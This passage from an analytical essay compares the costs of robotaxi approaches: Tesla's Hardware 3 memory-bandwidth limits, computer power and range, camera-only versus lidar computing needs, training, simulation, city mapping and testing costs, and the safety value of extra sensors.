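| Tesla AI4, or Hardware 4 | In current cars | Two chips with 16 GB of memory each |
| Tesla AI4.5 | Shipping | Apparently three chips |
| Tesla AI4 Plus | Planned for 2027 | 32 GB per chip, 64 GB in all |
| Baidu RT6 | Launched in 2022 | Up to 1,200 trillion operations a second |
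| Waymo, sixth generation | In service since 2026 | Waymo's own chips, at an estimated $14,000 |

Electrek (2026) lists the Tesla revisions, and Ro (2026) gives the memory sizes in *Tesla admits HW3 isn't enough for FSD*. Tesla said at its 2019 event that Hardware 3 performs 144 trillion operations a second and draws about 72 watts. Waymo's announcement of its sixth-generation system includes neither figure, so the two companies' computers can't be compared directly from these sources.

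Hardware 3's operations per second were a poor guide to what it could run because its weakness is memory bandwidth, the rate at which the processor can read data from memory. The computer has to read a network's parameters from memory each time it runs the network. If each parameter takes one byte, a network with P parameters that runs F times a second needs a bandwidth of at least P·F bytes a second.

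A computer that reads 200 gigabytes a second could run a network of at most 10 billion one-byte parameters 20 times a second. With an eighth of the bandwidth, it could run at most 1.25 billion at the same rate. *EponaX*, the camera-only planner from Horizon Robotics, has 3.1 billion parameters, so the slower computer could run it only eight times a second, and a car travelling at 20 metres a second would move 2.5 metres between runs. The real limits are lower because the camera images and the network's intermediate results use the same bandwidth. Engineers can store parameters less precisely or train a small network to copy a large one, but both methods usually lose some accuracy.

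From 2016, Tesla told buyers that every new car had the hardware for full self-driving. In April 2026, Musk said that about 4 million cars would need new computers and cameras to drive unsupervised (Quartz, 2026). Tesla then planned to refit them in small factories. In July, Musk said the cars would instead get a later generation of computer, which would not reach production until 2027 (Electrek, 2026). Lambert (2026) reports that Tesla skipped a shareholder question about the upgrade on its October earnings call.

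At the annual meeting in December, Musk blamed a fault in Hardware 3's memory controller, which he said cut the computer's bandwidth from a third of AI4's to an eighth. Schock (2026), in *Tesla HW3*, reports that the refit is practically ruled out and that owners can now expect a discount or a transfer of their FSD purchase. The reason may well be money. If a million of the 4 million owners had bought FSD and each refit cost $2,000, the refits would cost $2 billion in total.

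A company that owns its taxis can replace their computers when it needs more powerful ones, while Tesla has to keep supporting the cars it has sold. Tesla's robotaxis don't depend on Hardware 3, but the older cars with that computer contribute less to its plan for driverless cars everywhere than you would expect from how many there are.

### Power

A computer that draws 1 kilowatt in a car averaging 20 miles an hour uses 1,000/20 = 50 watt-hours a mile. At 15 cents a kilowatt-hour, that costs 0.75 cents a mile. Four lidar units drawing 20 watts each would add only 4 watt-hours a mile, or 0.06 cents.

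The effect on range is larger. An electric car that uses 250 watt-hours a mile to move would use 300 with the computer running, so a 75-kilowatt-hour battery would last 250 miles instead of 300. The taxi has to charge more often, and it earns nothing while charging. The computer uses the same power when the car is stopped in traffic, so it reduces range more in a slow downtown district than in a suburb.

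### Whether cameras need more computing

A camera-only car may need a bigger computer, because its software has to infer the distances that lidar measures. The NVIDIA depth network described earlier gives some support for this, since it became more accurate with a longer stretch of video, which takes more memory and calculation. Lidar can also support safety checks that need very little computing, such as the rover's monitor, which used no neural network.

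A car with several types of sensor still has to process images to read signs and lights, so a Waymo runs a camera encoder as well as the lidar and radar encoders that Dolgov described. It also has 13 cameras to Tesla's eight. Gary Black Tracker estimates that the Ojai's computer costs $14,000, more than its sensors. The estimate is consistent with this processing load, but it is only an investor's guess.

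Lidar probably accounts for a modest share of the extra computing. Eight 5-megapixel cameras taking 24 pictures a second would produce 960 million pixels a second. Lidars measuring 3 million points a second would add only 0.3% as many measurements. Scattered points can be awkward to process on chips designed for images, but lidar produces relatively few of them.

A multi-sensor car needs more computing than a camera-only car if both have the same cameras and image network. But if both must locate a pedestrian 100 metres away to within half a metre, the camera-only car probably needs more, and in fog or darkness it may fail however much computing it has. Research on planning offers a little evidence that camera-only systems can work with less computing. *PRIX*, a small camera-only planner, nearly matched the best lidar-equipped planner in its comparison, but accurate perception has little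 effect on scores in that benchmark.

### Training and simulation

The cost of training a driving model grows with the size of the model and the amount of data, but not with the number of cars that use it. If a company spends $500 million a year on training, that comes to about $2.50 a mile over the roughly 200 million miles Waymo's cars drive each year, or 5 cents a mile over 10 billion miles. The training cost per mile therefore depends far more on how many miles the fleet drives than on which sensors it uses.

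Extra sensors also seem to be a small part of Waymo's costs. Alphabet's Other Bets division, which includes Waymo, lost $7.51 billion in 2025, according to Parameter (2026). Adding $10,000 of sensors to each of about 4,000 cars would cost $40 million, around half of 1% of that loss. For the 50,000 cars that Hyundai reportedly hopes to supply, the extra sensors would cost $500 million, about 3% of the $16 billion Waymo raised in February.

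Engineers can use simulation to train driving software by trial and error (reinforcement learning) without endangering anyone, and to test each new version in thousands of recorded or invented situations before it reaches the road. Pony.ai trains its software in a learned simulator, and the newer version of the simulator is meant to identify where the software is weak and which data would help. The company warns that software can learn the wrong lessons if simulated traffic doesn't respond as real traffic would, and argues that only a large driverless fleet produces the data to correct this. That would favour Waymo, because Tesla's supervised cars don't show how traffic responds to their unassisted mistakes. Sacra's *Waymo vs. Tesla vs. Baidu* estimates that Tesla's cars nevertheless drive far more, about 1 billion miles a month to Waymo's 20 million.

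A simulated mile at 20 miles an hour represents three minutes of driving. If one rented processor costs $2 an hour and runs the simulation in real time, the mile costs 10 cents. Generating realistic raw camera and lidar data might take ten processors and cost $1 a mile. A camera-only company saves a little because it generates only images, while a multi-sensor company also needs matching lidar and radar data.

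### What each new city adds

Mapping is one of the smaller costs. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Debut in Biggest Texas Cities After New York Setback* (2026) reports that Waymo's Texas services started with zones of 25 to 60 square miles. Suppose a 60-square-mile zone has 1,200 miles of road and staff drive every mile ten times at 15 miles an hour. That would take 800 hours and cost $60,000 at $75 an hour for the car and driver. Checking the map would add $240,000 if it took five hours per mile of road at $40 an hour.

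Supervised testing costs more than mapping. The 450,000 test miles in the earlier example would take 22,500 hours at 20 miles an hour, which would cost about $1.7 million at the same rate. Mapping and testing together would then cost about $2 million. Spread over 200 taxis that each drive 60,000 miles a year for five years, that is 3.3 cents a mile, the same as the cost of the extra sensors. In a small city with 50 taxis, it would be 13 cents a mile.

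Remote staff cost still more. Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty at any time, for about 4 million miles of driving a week. At $30 an hour each, including overheads, that comes to about $353,000 a week, or 9 cents a mile.

| Cost | Assumption | Cents per mile |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity for the computer | 1 kilowatt at 20 miles an hour | 0.75 |
| Extra sensors | $10,000 over 300,000 miles | 3.3 |
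| Mapping and testing a city | $2 million, 200 taxis for five years | 3.3 |
| Remote assistance | 70 people on duty for 4 million miles a week | 9 |

If cars needed remote assistance twice as often in an unfamiliar city, the extra assistance would cost nearly three times as much as the sensors. A second sensor could partly pay for itself by preventing some of those requests, though many involve closures and junctions that lidar doesn't help with.

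Every operator also has to deal with local rules and set up charging and fleet management (InsideEVs, 2026). *Pony.ai Achieves Gen-7 Robotaxi Unit Economics Breakeven in Shenzhen* also lists maintenance, insurance, labour, parking and network infrastructure as running costs. Pony.ai says its lidar-equipped cars now cover all these costs in Shenzhen and Guangzhou. Some climates can require extra hardware, but Electrek reports that Waymo can swap sensor modules to suit local conditions, so its taxis in Phoenix need not carry equipment for snow.

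Skipping HD maps would save only $300,000 of the $2 million in this example. Tesla could save much more by replacing specialists' test miles with its customers' supervised miles, and that saving doesn't depend on which sensors the cars carry. Mapping may also be getting faster. Electrek argues that Waymo has streamlined it enough to start in two large cities within half a year.

### One model everywhere, or a model with local maps

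The work of retraining and retesting can grow faster than the number of cities. A new version of a driving model can perform worse in an old city while it improves in a new one, so the company has to test every version in every city where it operates. Waymo sent the release that caused its school bus trouble to its whole driverless fleet at once.

If a company opens 20 cities one at a time and retests its model in every city it serves at each opening, it runs 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 city tests, instead of the 20 it would run by testing only in the new city. At a million simulated miles per test and 10 cents a mile, the tests cost $21 million instead of $2 million. At $1 a mile, they would cost $210 million. Both companies face this cost, because Waymo's driving model also serves every city.

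Local maps reduce how much the model has to learn. The car can keep a map of a whole city in cheap storage and read only the few hundred metres around itself. A network that learns the same junctions from video stores them in its parameters, and the computer reads all of those parameters on every run, wherever the car is. The map therefore leaves more of a fixed computer's capacity for handling traffic. Correcting a junction on the map also avoids retesting the model in the other 19 cities.

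Detailed maps cost more to maintain with every mile of road they cover. On rural roads, where a taxi may pass once a day, keeping them current could cost more than the rides bring in. A general model costs almost nothing extra for each additional road, which makes it the better economic bet for Musk's goal of driving everywhere. Its advantage is less clear in dense cities, where the cost of mapping each street is spread over thousands of taxi trips.

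### What the savings buy in safety

A company with $1 billion to spend on cars could buy 20,000 at $50,000 each, or about 16,700 at $60,000 each with lidar and radar. Without the extra sensors, it would have 20% more cars and, other things equal, could drive 20% more miles.

With the growth curve used earlier for rare events, K = c·Nᵃ, 20% more data lowers the chance that the next event is of a new kind by about 9% if a is 0.5 and by 4% if a is 0.8. An extra sensor would improve safety in unfamiliar scenes by as much if it prevented about a tenth of the car's errors there. Lidar did better than that in the nuScenes comparison, finding 42% of the objects that the cameras missed, even though the two detectors missed many of the same objects. On these numbers, sensors are the better use of the money.

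Tesla's advantage in miles is about fiftyfold, much more than any savings on sensors could produce. It has this advantage because customers buy its cars and drive them. Tesla could now put cheap lidars on the cars it sells, but it would start with no lidar data from them, and it might have to explain to existing owners why their cars lack a sensor that the new ones need.

Driving more miles over a wider area also exposes the system to more kinds of rare events, and one model has to learn them all within the limits of the car's computer. Schock describes the FSD version for Hardware 3 cars as cut down and still needing supervision, so extra data does not help every car equally.

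At 3.3 cents a mile, the sensors cost about $33,000 per million miles. The US transport department values preventing one death at about $13 million, so the sensors would be worth their price if they prevented one death every 400 million miles. US drivers are involved in a fatal crash about once every 55 million miles. If a camera-only car had a fifth as many fatal crashes, lidar and radar would have to prevent well over half of the remaining deaths, or fewer if the injuries they prevented were also counted. At $800 a car, the price of four lidars at Hesai's average, they would have to prevent only one death every 5 billion miles or so.
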